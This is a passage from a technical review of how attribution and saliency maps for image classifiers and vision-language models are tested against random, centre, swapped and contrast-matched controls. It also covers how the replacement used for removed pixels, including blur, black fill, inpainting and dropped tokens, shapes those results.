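margin without overlap = A − a(T − A)/(1 − a) = (A − aT)/(1 − a)

Excluding overlap therefore divides the margin by 1 − a. Under these assumptions, positive and negative margins grow by the same factor, so a map that does worse than the random baseline still does worse. That factor is 1.11 when the region covers 10% of the image, 1.43 at 30% and 2 at 50%, so margins from papers with different overlap rules are on different scales.

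Real effects don't add up the way this calculation assumes. In the elephant experiment, the results at different patch sizes weren't simple averages of one another. The calculation also assumes that every pixel has the same chance of removal, which is true for scattered pixels but not for a solid square that has to fit inside the image.

When the region selected by the map covers 50% of the image, the only region of equal area that doesn't overlap it is the other half. Every random draw is then the same, and the test compares the half of the image the map ranks highest with the half it ranks lowest. This can still be informative, but it no longer compares the map with chance. Above 50%, any region of equal area must overlap the selected one.

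Solid shapes run out of non-overlapping positions at much smaller sizes. A 71 × 71 square fits into a 224 × 224 image in 154 × 154 = 23,716 positions. If the attributed region is a square of that size in the centre, only 3,835 of those positions, or 16%, don't overlap it, and all of them come within six pixels of the image's edge. Excluding overlap therefore also forces the control region into the margins of the picture, where photographers seldom put the subject.

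Some images may have no room for a matching random region. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) compared lesions in mammograms with regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, but only 1,276 of 1,345 images had space for one. Images with large regions will tend to be excluded, so the average is taken over a slightly different set of images.

A test that excludes overlap should state how many images it lost as a result. Allowing overlap makes little difference for small regions, but for regions above about a quarter of the image, it keeps more images and more possible positions.

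### Shifting, flipping and rotating the map

A tester can match the shape of an attributed region most closely by shifting, flipping or rotating the whole map so that it no longer lines up with the image. This preserves the region's area at any cut-off, along with its blobs and specks. It also preserves the ranking of the scores, so the tester can run a full deletion curve with the moved map.

The simplest shift lets pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the opposite side. A 224 × 224 map has 50,175 such shifts, excluding the original position. A shift may split a blob between two edges, but no part of the region is lost.

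The shift has to be large enough to limit overlap with the original region. A 71-pixel square moved sideways by 45 pixels, or 20% of the image's width, still covers 37% of its old position. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which proposes a method for training vision-language models, moved boxes around the objects named in counting questions by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's shorter side and found no consistent decline in the measured dependence on the boxes. The test used only 41 examples, so it could have missed a modest decline. Still, a box moved that little may contain much of the same object, which makes it a poor control.

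Flips and rotations keep the region's shape intact and every pixel at the same distance from the centre, which is useful because position affects the result. A square map has three rotations by quarter turns and four mirror images. But a blob in the centre lands on itself, so the control removes almost the same pixels as the map. Symmetrical subjects are also a problem. If a map highlights the left eye in a portrait, its mirror image may highlight the right eye. Removing either one could cause a similar drop, so a small margin wouldn't mean that the map was wrong.

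Two searches of recent preprints found no study that uses shifted, flipped or rotated attribution maps as a baseline, though searches this short could easily have missed one. Brain imaging researchers already use a similar baseline, called a spin test. They project a map of the brain's surface onto a sphere, rotate it at random and recompute its match with a second map. The rotation preserves the map's smoothness but breaks its alignment with the anatomy.

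Jaheen's mammography study comes close to this for images. Jaheen filled in the lesion and a 5-mm zone around it from the surrounding tissue and recorded the fall in the classifier's calibrated malignancy score. The baseline was the mean fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. By this measure, the classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts than on those in other breasts. The difference was 0.34 on the model's log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52).

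Jaheen moved a radiologist's outline of the lesion, so the comparison tests how much the classifier relies on the lesion, independently of any attribution map. The same procedure would test a map if the tester replaced the outline with the region the map highlights.

### Equal-area controls in vision-language models

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) also matched area to annotated regions in *Look at Where You Think*. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model that reasons at length before it answers, on multiple-choice questions from V* Bench and from TreeBench, where questions often relate several objects. They masked the box around the evidence for the answer in one run and a region of equal area elsewhere in another.

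Accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence masked and 59.2% with the control masked. The gap, calculated from unrounded accuracies, was 22.1 points (95% confidence interval 17.2 to 27.1). Masking the control changed accuracy by 1.1 points compared with the original images, and the interval for that change included zero. General damage from the mask therefore explains very little of the accuracy lost when the evidence was masked.

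The gap varied with the size of the evidence box. In this table, the accuracy with evidence masked is the control accuracy minus the gap:

| Box's share of the image | Questions | Control masked | Evidence masked | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21% | 174 | 70.1% | 42.5% | 27.6 (19.0 to 36.2) |
| 0.21% to 2.4% | 175 | 62.3% | 37.2% | 25.1 (16.6 to 33.7) |
| Above 2.4% | 175 | 45.1% | 31.4% | 13.7 (4.6 to 22.9) |

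Wang and colleagues conclude that masking the evidence lowers accuracy more as the box shrinks. However, the first two groups hardly differ, and the third had a lower control accuracy. As a share of control accuracy, the losses are 39%, 40% and 30%. The mix of questions may also matter, since the gap was 38.7 points on V* Bench, whose questions concern a single small object, and 12.6 points on TreeBench. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing small and large boxes within the same benchmark.

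The control limited the sample here too. The analysis covers 524 of the 596 questions in V* Bench and TreeBench, because the boxes in the other 72, all from TreeBench, left no room for a control of equal area.

Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, giving the language part of the model only the visual tokens inside the evidence box, each of which represents a small part of the image. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for the full image and 38.0% for an equal area of other tokens. The control is needed here too, because a model can score well above zero on multiple-choice questions without seeing the evidence.

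*Evidence-RL* builds area matching into a training reward. For each answer, the method replaces the visual tokens in an evidence region with the mean of neighbouring tokens and measures how far the log-likelihood of the answer falls. It does the same for three random boxes of matching area. The overlap between a random box and the evidence region must be at most 5% of the area they cover together, so a random box of equal size can cover up to 9.5% of the evidence region.

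The margin then compares the fall for the evidence region, s(evidence), with the falls for the random boxes:

m = tanh( [s(evidence) − mean of s(random)] / [standard deviation of s(random) + ε] )

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Unlike a plain margin over random, m depends on how much the falls from the random boxes vary. For example, if the evidence region gives a fall of 1.0 and the random boxes give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the random mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so m is almost exactly 1. If the random boxes instead give 0, 0.5 and 1.0, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.5, so m is 0.76. Three boxes give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so m can change considerably from one draw to the next.

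The paper checks its random boxes by substituting a random object box for the evidence region. The substitute should beat its controls about half the time, and it did so in 48.7% of cases, compared with 63.6% for the original boxes. The average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. On a model that hadn't yet received this training, the signal was 1.534 for evidence regions, 0.566 for random regions and 0.520 for shifted ones. The correlation between the masked area and the reward was only 0.080, so the model had little to gain from larger regions.

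The shape match is weaker, because the method uses a random set of tokens of the same total size when no suitable box fits. The control is then a scatter of tokens instead of a solid box. This is most likely to happen for images with large evidence regions.

Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) used scattered patches as the intended control in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They trained models on physics problems and added a reward for attention to the non-white parts of each picture. To test whether the location of those parts mattered, they instead rewarded attention to randomly chosen patches of the same total area. Each image kept the same random patches for every answer, so the model could learn to attend to them.

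Molmo 2 (7 billion parameters) scored 0.115 on average with the real foreground and 0.121 with the area-matched patches. Random patches covering 10%, 25% and 50% of the image gave scores from 0.114 to 0.115. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.013 for the real foreground. But adding noise to the attention values cut the score to 0.066 or lower. Lilienthal and colleagues infer that the reward has to reflect the model's own attention, but that it doesn't matter which patches the reward favours.

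Both controls are used to train a model, so their results don't measure the faithfulness of an attribution map. *Evidence-RL* removes information from a region, and its sampling rule would work in a deletion test with little change. Lilienthal and colleagues leave the image intact and use random patches to change the model's reward for attending to a place, so their results don't show whether its answers would get worse if that place were blank.

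## Matching where the region lies and what it contains

A random region can match the attributed region in area and shape and still be too weak a baseline. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a region drawn uniformly at random lands mostly on background. This centre bias favours even a map that highlights the middle of every photograph and so contains no information about the model. Such a map will often cover the subject, and removing a dog usually lowers the probability of "dog" more than removing a patch of lawn does.

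### Where the subject of a photograph lies

Schauerte and Stiefelhagen (2018), in *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images*, measured the centre bias in 1,000 photographs from the web, each with its main object outlined. With every image rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in both directions, the objects' centres averaged (0.502, 0.502), almost exactly the middle. They lay in all directions from the middle about equally often, and their distances from it followed half of a bell curve, with short distances the most common.

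The reported variances imply that about three quarters of the objects are centred inside an ellipse half as wide and half as high as the image. A uniformly random point would land in that ellipse only 20% of the time. The bias may be weaker in other collections, because people selected these photographs for having a distinct object.

Guessing the average object location can work well, depending on the dataset. In *Salient Object Detection*, Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2015) compared 40 methods for finding the main objects in a picture with a baseline that averages all the human-drawn outlines in a dataset and gives the same answer for every image. One of their scores is the probability that an object pixel ranks above a background pixel, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The average outline scored 0.863 on one dataset and 0.736 on SED2, whose images usually have two objects near opposite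 borders. By a different score, it beat 11 of the 29 purpose-built methods on one dataset and none on SED2. A tester should therefore check how strong the location bias is in the images at hand.

### Controls for location

The simplest control is a central blob, which ranks pixels by how close they are to the middle. Any score that falls steadily with distance gives the same ranking, so the width of the blob does not affect a deletion curve. On a 224 × 224 image, the first 10% of pixels form a disc with a radius of about 40 pixels.

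A central blob is a poor control when the evidence tends to lie elsewhere. In one test on forged images, a centre control scored below random. The tester can instead place random regions where attributed regions usually lie. To do this, the tester records the centre of the attributed region in every image, then picks each random region's position from the centres recorded for the other images. For a full deletion curve, the tester can average the maps of all the other images. Converting each map's scores to ranks first prevents a few maps with very large values from dominating the average.

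Swapping maps goes further by applying to each image a map that the same method made for a different image. The swapped map keeps the method's usual locations, sizes and shapes but has no connection to the new image. Shifting a map does nearly the reverse, since it preserves the exact shape and discards the location. A swapped map isn't a model-blind control, because the method used the model to make it.

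The tester must also decide whether the two images should share a predicted class. Photographs of cars often have similar layouts, with the wheels in about the same place. For a car image, a map borrowed from another car image is therefore a harder control than one borrowed from a goldfish image, and it comes closer to testing whether the map being tested reflects that particular car.

### How eye-movement research handles the centre

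Researchers who predict where people look in a picture ran into this problem earlier. Their "saliency maps" predict human gaze rather than explain a model. The usual score is the probability that a point someone looked at ranks above a point drawn at random from the image. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) notes that a plain Gaussian blob often beats real models on this score, because people often look at the middle.

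Reporting the score of a centre-only model makes the other scores easier to judge. The gaze model introduced in *Deep Gaze I* (2014) scored 84.40%, the best earlier model scored 82.57%, and a centre-only model scored 78.31%. The newer model's gain of 1.83 points looks small on its own, but it makes the margin over the centre-only model 43% larger (6.09 points, up from 4.26).

The other remedy is shuffled scoring, which draws the comparison points from places where people looked in *other* images (*What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, 2016). A centre-only model then scores 0.5, because it covers as many of the comparison points as of the real ones. Swapped attribution maps follow the same logic. Gaze researchers still use shuffled scoring. *Directing gaze to maximize surface color information from natural scenes* builds a baseline for each scene by replacing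 its observers' gaze points with an equal number drawn from the pooled gaze points of all the scenes.

### A centre control on video

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) published results for a random and a centre control side by side in *READ*. READ is an attribution method for video classifiers that process a clip as one long sequence of patches. They tested it on the classifier VideoMamba-S with three datasets: Something-Something v2 (people handling objects), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (instructional videos). In the spatial test, they ranked the patches within each frame, filled missing patches with a mean colour, and subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so higher scores are better.

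| Map | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.029 | −0.032 |
| Centre | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.281 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| READ | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| MambaLRP | 0.451 | 0.536 | 0.564 |

Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM, and MambaLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to this kind of network.

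The random scores are below zero, although a random order should average zero when the two tests mirror each other. The choice of steps probably explains this. Trędowicz and colleagues removed or restored from 1/16 to 14/16 of the patches. Insertion therefore leaves between 1/16 and 14/16 of them visible, and deletion leaves between 15/16 and 2/16. The shares from 2/16 to 14/16 occur in both tests and cancel for a random order. Insertion also has one nearly empty frame, and deletion has one nearly complete frame. Write h(s) for the average probability when a random share s is visible. If the area is the plain average of the 14 outputs, then:

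random score = [h(1/16) − h(15/16)] / 14

This is negative whenever the classifier does better with more of the picture. A score of −0.031 requires the probability to be 0.43 higher with 15/16 of the patches visible than with 1/16, which is plausible. The trapezoid rule gives an offset of similar size.

Margins should therefore be measured from the random score, not from zero. Layer-CAM's margins over random are 0.312 on Something-Something v2, 0.270 on Kinetics-400 and 0.241 on COIN. The centre control, a fixed blob, has margins of 0.132, 0.082 and 0.041, which are 42%, 30% and 17% of Layer-CAM's. The choice of control also changes where Layer-CAM seems to work best. Its margin over random is largest on Something-Something v2, but its margin over the centre control is slightly larger on COIN (0.200) than on Something-Something v2 (0.180).

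Location may not account for all of the centre control's advantage over the random one. Trędowicz and colleagues selected the top 1/16 of patches and measured the share that touch another selected patch. It was 100% for the centre control, between 72% and 77% for Layer-CAM and 21% for the random control. The centre and random controls differ in shape as well as location. Testing solid discs at random positions would separate the two effects.

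Trędowicz and colleagues also tested localisation on 300 clips from Something-Something v2, checking whether the highest point of each map fell inside a box around a hand or an object. The centre control succeeded in 70% of frames, Layer-CAM in 66% and the random baseline in 44%. Layer-CAM had clearly beaten the centre control in the removal test, so agreement with a box is a poor substitute for that test, even when a centre control is included.

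The temporal test, which ranks whole frames, lacks an equivalent control, because the centre map is the same in every frame and so cannot rank them. Yet the attribution maps are strongly biased towards the first frame. In one of its two passes, the classifier processes this frame just before it reads out the result. Layer-CAM gave it the highest score in 86.7% of Kinetics-400 clips, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. Swapped maps would share this bias, so they would show how much of a temporal score comes from ranking the first frame highest regardless of content.

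### Contrast, texture and edges

Two regions in equally central places can still differ in what they contain. Removing a patch of clear sky barely changes the picture, while removing a patch of fur changes it a great deal. For a region of n pixels with values xᵢ, mean μ and standard deviation σ, replacing every pixel with a constant c changes the image by

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c)² = σ² + (μ − c)²

If c is the region's own mean colour, the change is σ². On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the change is 25 for sky with a standard deviation of 5 and 2,500 for fur with a standard deviation of 50. The network's response needn't grow in proportion, but filling the random region of sky alters the image much less than filling the attributed region of fur.

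A tester can match contrast by drawing many candidate regions and keeping those whose standard deviation is within, for example, 10% of the attributed region's. If the replacement is a fixed colour such as black, the mean brightness should match too, because of the second term. Standard deviation doesn't measure how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth gradient and a fine stripe can have the same value. Matching the average edge strength as well removes most of this problem. In a picture of a bird against the sky, no background region may qualify, and the tester has to drop the image or loosen the limit.

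An edge map, such as the one Hooker and colleagues produced with a Sobel filter, applies the same idea to a whole removal order. Its thin outlines resemble those of a gradient map. For a smooth method such as Grad-CAM, the tester should blur the edge map first, or the comparison will also depend on shape.

### Separate baselines for centre, object and contrast

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used content controls that would transfer well to attribution maps. They studied whether people can better predict how covering part of a photograph affects a unit in a network if they see pictures of what the unit responds to. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90 × 90 square covered in a different place, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. The researchers had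 tried every position and used the two that left the activation lowest and highest. They filled each square with the average colour of the pixels it hid.

They compared people with four simple rules:

- Choose the copy whose square is farther from the centre.
- Choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object.
- Choose the copy whose square hides pixels with the lower standard deviation.
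- Choose the copy whose square hides the part people are less likely to look at, according to a gaze model.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who saw no explanatory pictures were right 60% of the time, and those who saw them were right about 67% of the time. The object and contrast rules each reached 63% without any information about the unit, so either rule alone achieved about three quarters of the advantage over guessing that people had with the pictures.

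The object rule may be more accurate than its 63% score. Three of the researchers judged by eye which square hid less of the main object. In 58 of 180 trials they had very little confidence, often because there was no main object, and they replaced those answers with coin flips. If the coin flips were right half the time, the rule was right in about 69% of the other trials. People may also have done better on those other trials, so this doesn't show that the rule was more accurate than they were.

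Separate rules are useful because each isolates one property. A single baseline that favoured large, central, detailed objects might score higher, but it wouldn't show which property mattered. For an attribution map, the corresponding baselines are a central blob, an object mask, a contrast map and the output of a gaze model, all tested on the same images with the same area. Zimmermann and colleagues studied single units rather than whole predictions, so their percentages don't indicate how strong each baseline would be in a deletion test.

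### Would a map of the hand have won too?

An object control would have changed what the result in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* could support. The paper takes Grad-CAM's lower deletion area (0.081, against 0.211 for a random pixel order, the only control) as confirmation that the highlighted region is the evidence the network uses. The classifier distinguishes 38 hand signs, so nearly all the useful information is in the hand. A hand detector would rank the hand's pixels first without running the classifier, and deleting them would probably make the classifier's probability collapse too.

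Some of the study's other results suggest that covering the hand accounts for much of Grad-CAM's score. Grad-CAM++, a variant with tighter maps, mostly highlighted the fingers that form the sign, while Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and slightly beyond. Grad-CAM++ scored worse on both deletion (0.110) and insertion (0.774 against Grad-CAM's 0.888). The researchers attribute this to the network gathering evidence from the whole hand. If they are right, a plain outline of the hand might do about as well as Grad-CAM. In all five misclassified images they examined, the maps for the correct sign and the wrong one fell on the same hand.

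Their weight-randomisation check shows that Grad-CAM wasn't simply tracing shapes in the photograph, because the maps became almost uniform after they randomised the last stage of the network and its classifier head. But a trained network can contain features that respond to hands in general. A map built from those features would pass this check and still give little evidence of which parts of the hand determined the predicted sign.

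The hand also contains more than one kind of evidence. When the researchers retrained the network and tested it on six people whose images it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 85.18%, compared with 96.37% on the usual split. They attribute the gap to the network recognising familiar signers, for example by the shape of their hands. A map centred on the hand can't distinguish a network that reads the sign from one that partly recognises the signer.

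A useful control would delete the pixels inside an outline of the hand in random order, then the rest of the image. If Grad-CAM beat that order, its ranking would contain information beyond the position of the hand. The study's practical concern was whether the classifier relies on the hand or the background. The researchers could test this without an attribution map by masking the hand in one run and an equal area of background in another, as Wang and colleagues did with evidence boxes.

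### When matching removes a real effect

The main objection to these controls is that they can subtract the effect a tester wants to measure, which epidemiologists call over-matching. Suppose a classifier works on passport photographs, all aligned the same way, and uses only a small patch between the eyes. A perfectly faithful map highlights that patch in every image, but so do a control drawn from the average location and a swapped map. The faithful map therefore has zero margin over either control.

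Shuffled scoring has had this problem in gaze prediction. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* points out that a model that correctly predicts that people look at the centre scores worse than one that leaves the centre out. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that the shuffled score may favour "anti-center" predictions, which lean towards the edges of the picture. In an example from *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*, a model's prediction got a higher shuffled score than the map of where people had actually looked. *DeepGaze II* (2016) was therefore entered in a public benchmark with two sets of maps, one with the centre bias for the ordinary score and one without it for the shuffled score.

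An attribution map has to stay as the method made it, but a tester can report its margin over more than one control. Suppose removing the attributed region lowers the probability by 0.50, a uniformly random region of the same shape lowers it by 0.10, and a region at the average location lowers it by 0.35. The margins are 0.40 and 0.15. Both can be correct, since they answer different questions:

| Control | Question the margin answers |
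|---|---|
| Uniformly random region of equal area and shape | Does this region matter more to the prediction than an arbitrary part of the image? |
| Central blob or average location | Does the map add anything to knowing where the evidence usually lies? |
| Swapped map | Does the map fit this image better than a map made for another one? |
| Edge map or contrast-matched region | Does removing the region do more than removing the same amount of visual detail? |
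| Object mask | Does the map show more than where the object is? |

For the passport classifier, the uniform control correctly shows whether the model used the highlighted patch. The swapped map correctly shows that a map identical for every photograph can't explain why two of them received different predictions. The zero margin over the swapped map doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful. In the example with a score of 0.40, 0.25 was available from the average location, so 0.40 overstates the map's value.

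Testers can sometimes separate location from content by changing the images. Wolf and Lappe (2021), in *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images*, did this for gaze by showing people pictures in which a prominent object competed with the centre. Early eye movements were biased towards the centre whatever the instructions, but the object attracted them more strongly. Borji and colleagues selected 1,000 photographs with off-centre objects and rescored every method. One method's score fell from 0.951 to 0.888, while another's rose from 0.930 to 0.942, so the full dataset had inflated the scores of some methods but not others.

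For an attribution map, the tester could select photographs in which the subject lies near an edge, or crop ordinary ones to put it there. If the attributed region follows the subject and removing it still causes a large drop, a preference for the centre can't explain the result. Selection is safer than cropping, which also removes context and may produce pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on.

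Where neither is practical, a tester can use regression instead of matching. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* (Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz, 2017) used a statistical model to test how well saliency models predict gaze beyond central bias. A tester could remove many regions from each image and model the drop as a function of the region's attribution score, its distance from the centre and its contrast. This uses every region, including those that have no close match. But if the highest scores always fall on central, detailed regions, the three effects will be very hard to separate and the estimates will be uncertain.

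## How the replacement for removed pixels changes the comparison

A random region can match the attributed region in size, shape and distance from the centre and still react differently to the same replacement. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog on snow, and a tester removes the dog in one run and an equal area of snow in another. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, let the dog's pixels have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, and the snow's a mean of 230 and a standard deviation of 10. The contrast formula, σ² + (μ − c)², gives these average squared changes:

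| Replacement | Change to the dog | Change to the snow |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1,300 | 53,000 |
| Grey (120) | 8,500 | 12,200 |
| White (255) | 51,025 | 725 |

Replacing pixels with black changes the snow about 40 times as much as the dog, and blacking out the dog leaves a silhouette that the classifier may still recognise. Replacing them with white makes the dog disappear into the snow and hardly changes the random patch. A faithful map of the dog could therefore score worse than the random region with black and much better with white.

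### What each replacement removes, leaves and adds

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | All colour and detail inside the region | The region's outline | A dark patch with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | All colour and detail inside the region | The region's outline | A flat grey or brownish patch, usually with less contrast |
| Blur | Edges, fine texture and lettering | Coarse colour and layout | A soft patch, sometimes with a faint seam |
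| Random noise | The original values, if the noise overwrites them | The region's outline | Strong fine texture |
| Inpainting | Content that the surroundings don't predict | Content that they do predict | New, realistic content |
| Dropping patches | Everything the network receives from those patches | The positions of the gaps | No new pixels, but an unusually small set of patches |

Papers don't always specify the replacement clearly. Many networks subtract the training images' mean colour from every input, so setting a pixel to zero makes it black before that step but the mean colour after it. "Noise" can mean adding random values to the original pixels rather than replacing them, which leaves some of the original content.

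Inpainting uses a second model to fill the removed region with plausible content. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, illustrate a problem with this using the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map highlights the snow. When the tester removes it, the inpainting model fills the gap with snow again because the rest of the scene is snowy, so the prediction doesn't fall. If a random region covers the animal, the model fills that with snow too, which adds evidence for the prediction. Inpainting is safer when the surroundings don't predict the evidence, as when Jaheen filled in lesions from nearby tissue.

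Dropping patches avoids the need for replacement pixels, but it works only with networks that can process an incomplete set of patches. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) therefore removed patches by deleting their tokens. A convolutional network, by contrast, slides filters across a complete grid and needs a value at every position.

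When tokens are dropped, the random control must also consist of whole patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch belongs to the removed region, so single pixels scattered across the image would remove all of it.

The content that replaces removed pixels can cause distribution shift, a problem that *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) raises about both deletion and insertion. Picard and colleagues measured this shift as the distance between an altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal feature space. They used the drop in class scores to measure how much information a replacement removed. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data.

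They also ran the model on images made entirely of replacement pixels. For most replacements, the model confidently predicted some class, although the image contained nothing to classify. A tester can repeat this check with one run per replacement. If the model gives such an image a high probability of "jigsaw puzzle", removing *any* region may push its predictions toward that class.

### How a blur depends on the size of the region

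A blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels in a window around it, called the kernel. When the kernel is wider than the region, much of the fill comes from the surroundings, but a narrower kernel fills the middle of the region with a smoothed version of its own content.

Take a plain average over a 23 × 23 window, the width that *FRInGe* uses for a 224 × 224 image. For the pixel at the centre of a square region, the share of the fill that comes from the region itself is:

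| Removed region | Share from the region itself |
|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.2% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 48% |
| 71 × 71 pixels | 100% |

For almost half the pixels in the 71 × 71 square, the fill comes entirely from inside the square. The square is about three windows wide, so roughly a 3 × 3 grid of its colours remains. A classifier that relies on coarse colour may lose very little.

Blurring a small region may remove little evidence for a different reason. If the tester blurs a 16 × 16 patch on a dog's flank, the patch stays about the same colour as the surrounding fur and the rest of the dog remains visible, so the blur leaves no conspicuous hole and removes hardly any evidence. The same blur over the dog's eye could completely remove an important feature, so the effect depends on the size of the feature as well as the size of the region.

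A deletion curve with a fixed kernel therefore measures different things at different steps. Early on, the removed regions are small and take much of their fill from their surroundings. Later, they join into large areas that keep more of their own coarse content.

A blur can be weaker than its stated settings imply. Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and a 21-pixel kernel. That kernel cuts the Gaussian off only one standard deviation from its centre, which reduces the standard deviation of the weights to about 5.6 pixels. They could roughly tell what many photographs showed even after blurring the whole image.

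The same map can score much higher when the removed pixels are replaced with a blurred copy of the image instead of grey. *What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output. Across ten images, the average class probability was 0.682 when the other pixels were grey and 0.934 when they were blurred. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it rose from 0.261 to 1.000. SEAMS had used blurred content when choosing its pixels, which favours the blurred test. But the blurred copy also gives the model evidence about the class, and without a random mask in the same test, it is impossible to say how much of the 0.934 comes from that evidence.

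### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors that come from the removed area instead of the remaining image. When they blacked out a random half of the 16 × 16 patches in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a grid of black squares resembles.

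Removing the least salient patches first also changed predictions quickly, so lost evidence can't be the main cause of the changes. With a quarter of the image masked, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. Replacing the removed pixels with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

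Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens from a vision transformer substantially reduced missingness bias. But blacking out patches on the same kind of transformer also caused much less bias than on ResNet-50, so part of the improvement came from the network rather than from how they removed the patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias at all, which is a stronger claim than these experiments support.

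They also showed what the bias does to a comparison with random regions. They used LIME, an attribution method that switches parts of the image on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. They then removed the top-scoring patches and counted how many predictions changed. Each network received four sets of maps:

- LIME maps of that network
- LIME maps of the same architecture, trained from a different random start
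- LIME maps of the other architecture
- random maps

When patches were blacked out for ResNet-50, all four sets of maps changed predictions at about the same rate. When tokens were dropped for the transformer, its own LIME maps changed predictions fastest, followed by its twin's. The ResNet maps and the random maps changed few predictions.

The tie on ResNet-50 may have occurred because LIME's maps for that network are poor, since LIME itself blacks out patches to make them, or because the test fails to distinguish good maps from random ones. LIME made the transformer's maps by dropping tokens instead, and these also tied with random on ResNet-50, which suggests that the problem is the test. This evidence is indirect, since the two networks may rely on different parts of an image. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with missing patches separated the scores of the four sets of maps, but it could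 have improved both the maps and the test.

A random mask contains no information about the image's class, but it can still push the prediction towards a particular class. If random black patches alone bring the probability of "dog" close to zero, masking the attributed region can't lower it much further, so even a very good map beats the random baseline by only a small margin. Scattered black squares probably look more like a crossword than one solid block does, so masking scattered squares can lower the probability of the correct class more than masking a compact attributed region. On a photograph of a crossword, the same scattered mask may raise that probability.

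This matters most when there are few classes. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Black patches over irrelevant areas pushed its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible, and the bias persisted when the black patches avoided the central ones most likely to contain the tumour. Blacking out random patches therefore lowers the probability of the correct class on a tumour scan and may raise it on a healthy one. These effects could both be large but nearly cancel in an average over the two groups, so a tester should report the random result separately for each class.

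Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a model predicts "tumour" and "healthy" equally often on clean scans but predicts "healthy" on 90% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If masking instead switches equal numbers of predictions in each direction, the frequencies stay at 50% and the divergence is zero, although many individual predictions are wrong. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that the replacement is harmless.

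MCal reduces this skew by applying a linear correction to the network's class scores, leaving the network itself unchanged. The correction is fitted on randomly masked images so that it reproduces the model's predictions on the clean versions. It reduced the skew consistently, while changing the replacement gave inconsistent results. But in a faithfulness test, the correction could also offset some of the drop caused by real loss of evidence, because its training target is always the clean prediction. The tester would have to apply the same correction to the attributed and random regions, and check that a correction fitted on scattered patches also works for solid regions.

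### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

Poolpol and colleagues compared four replacements for removed pixels on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They rescaled the scans to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their "black" was −10 and their "white" was +10, both outside the range of values in the test scans. The third replacement was the lowest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the network from using the hidden patches, much as dropping them would.

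This table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Removal order | Black | Lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

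Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine a transformer's attention with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues also tested GMAR, but they report two different values for it under attention masking (0.412 and 0.445 for one version), so its figures are hard to use.

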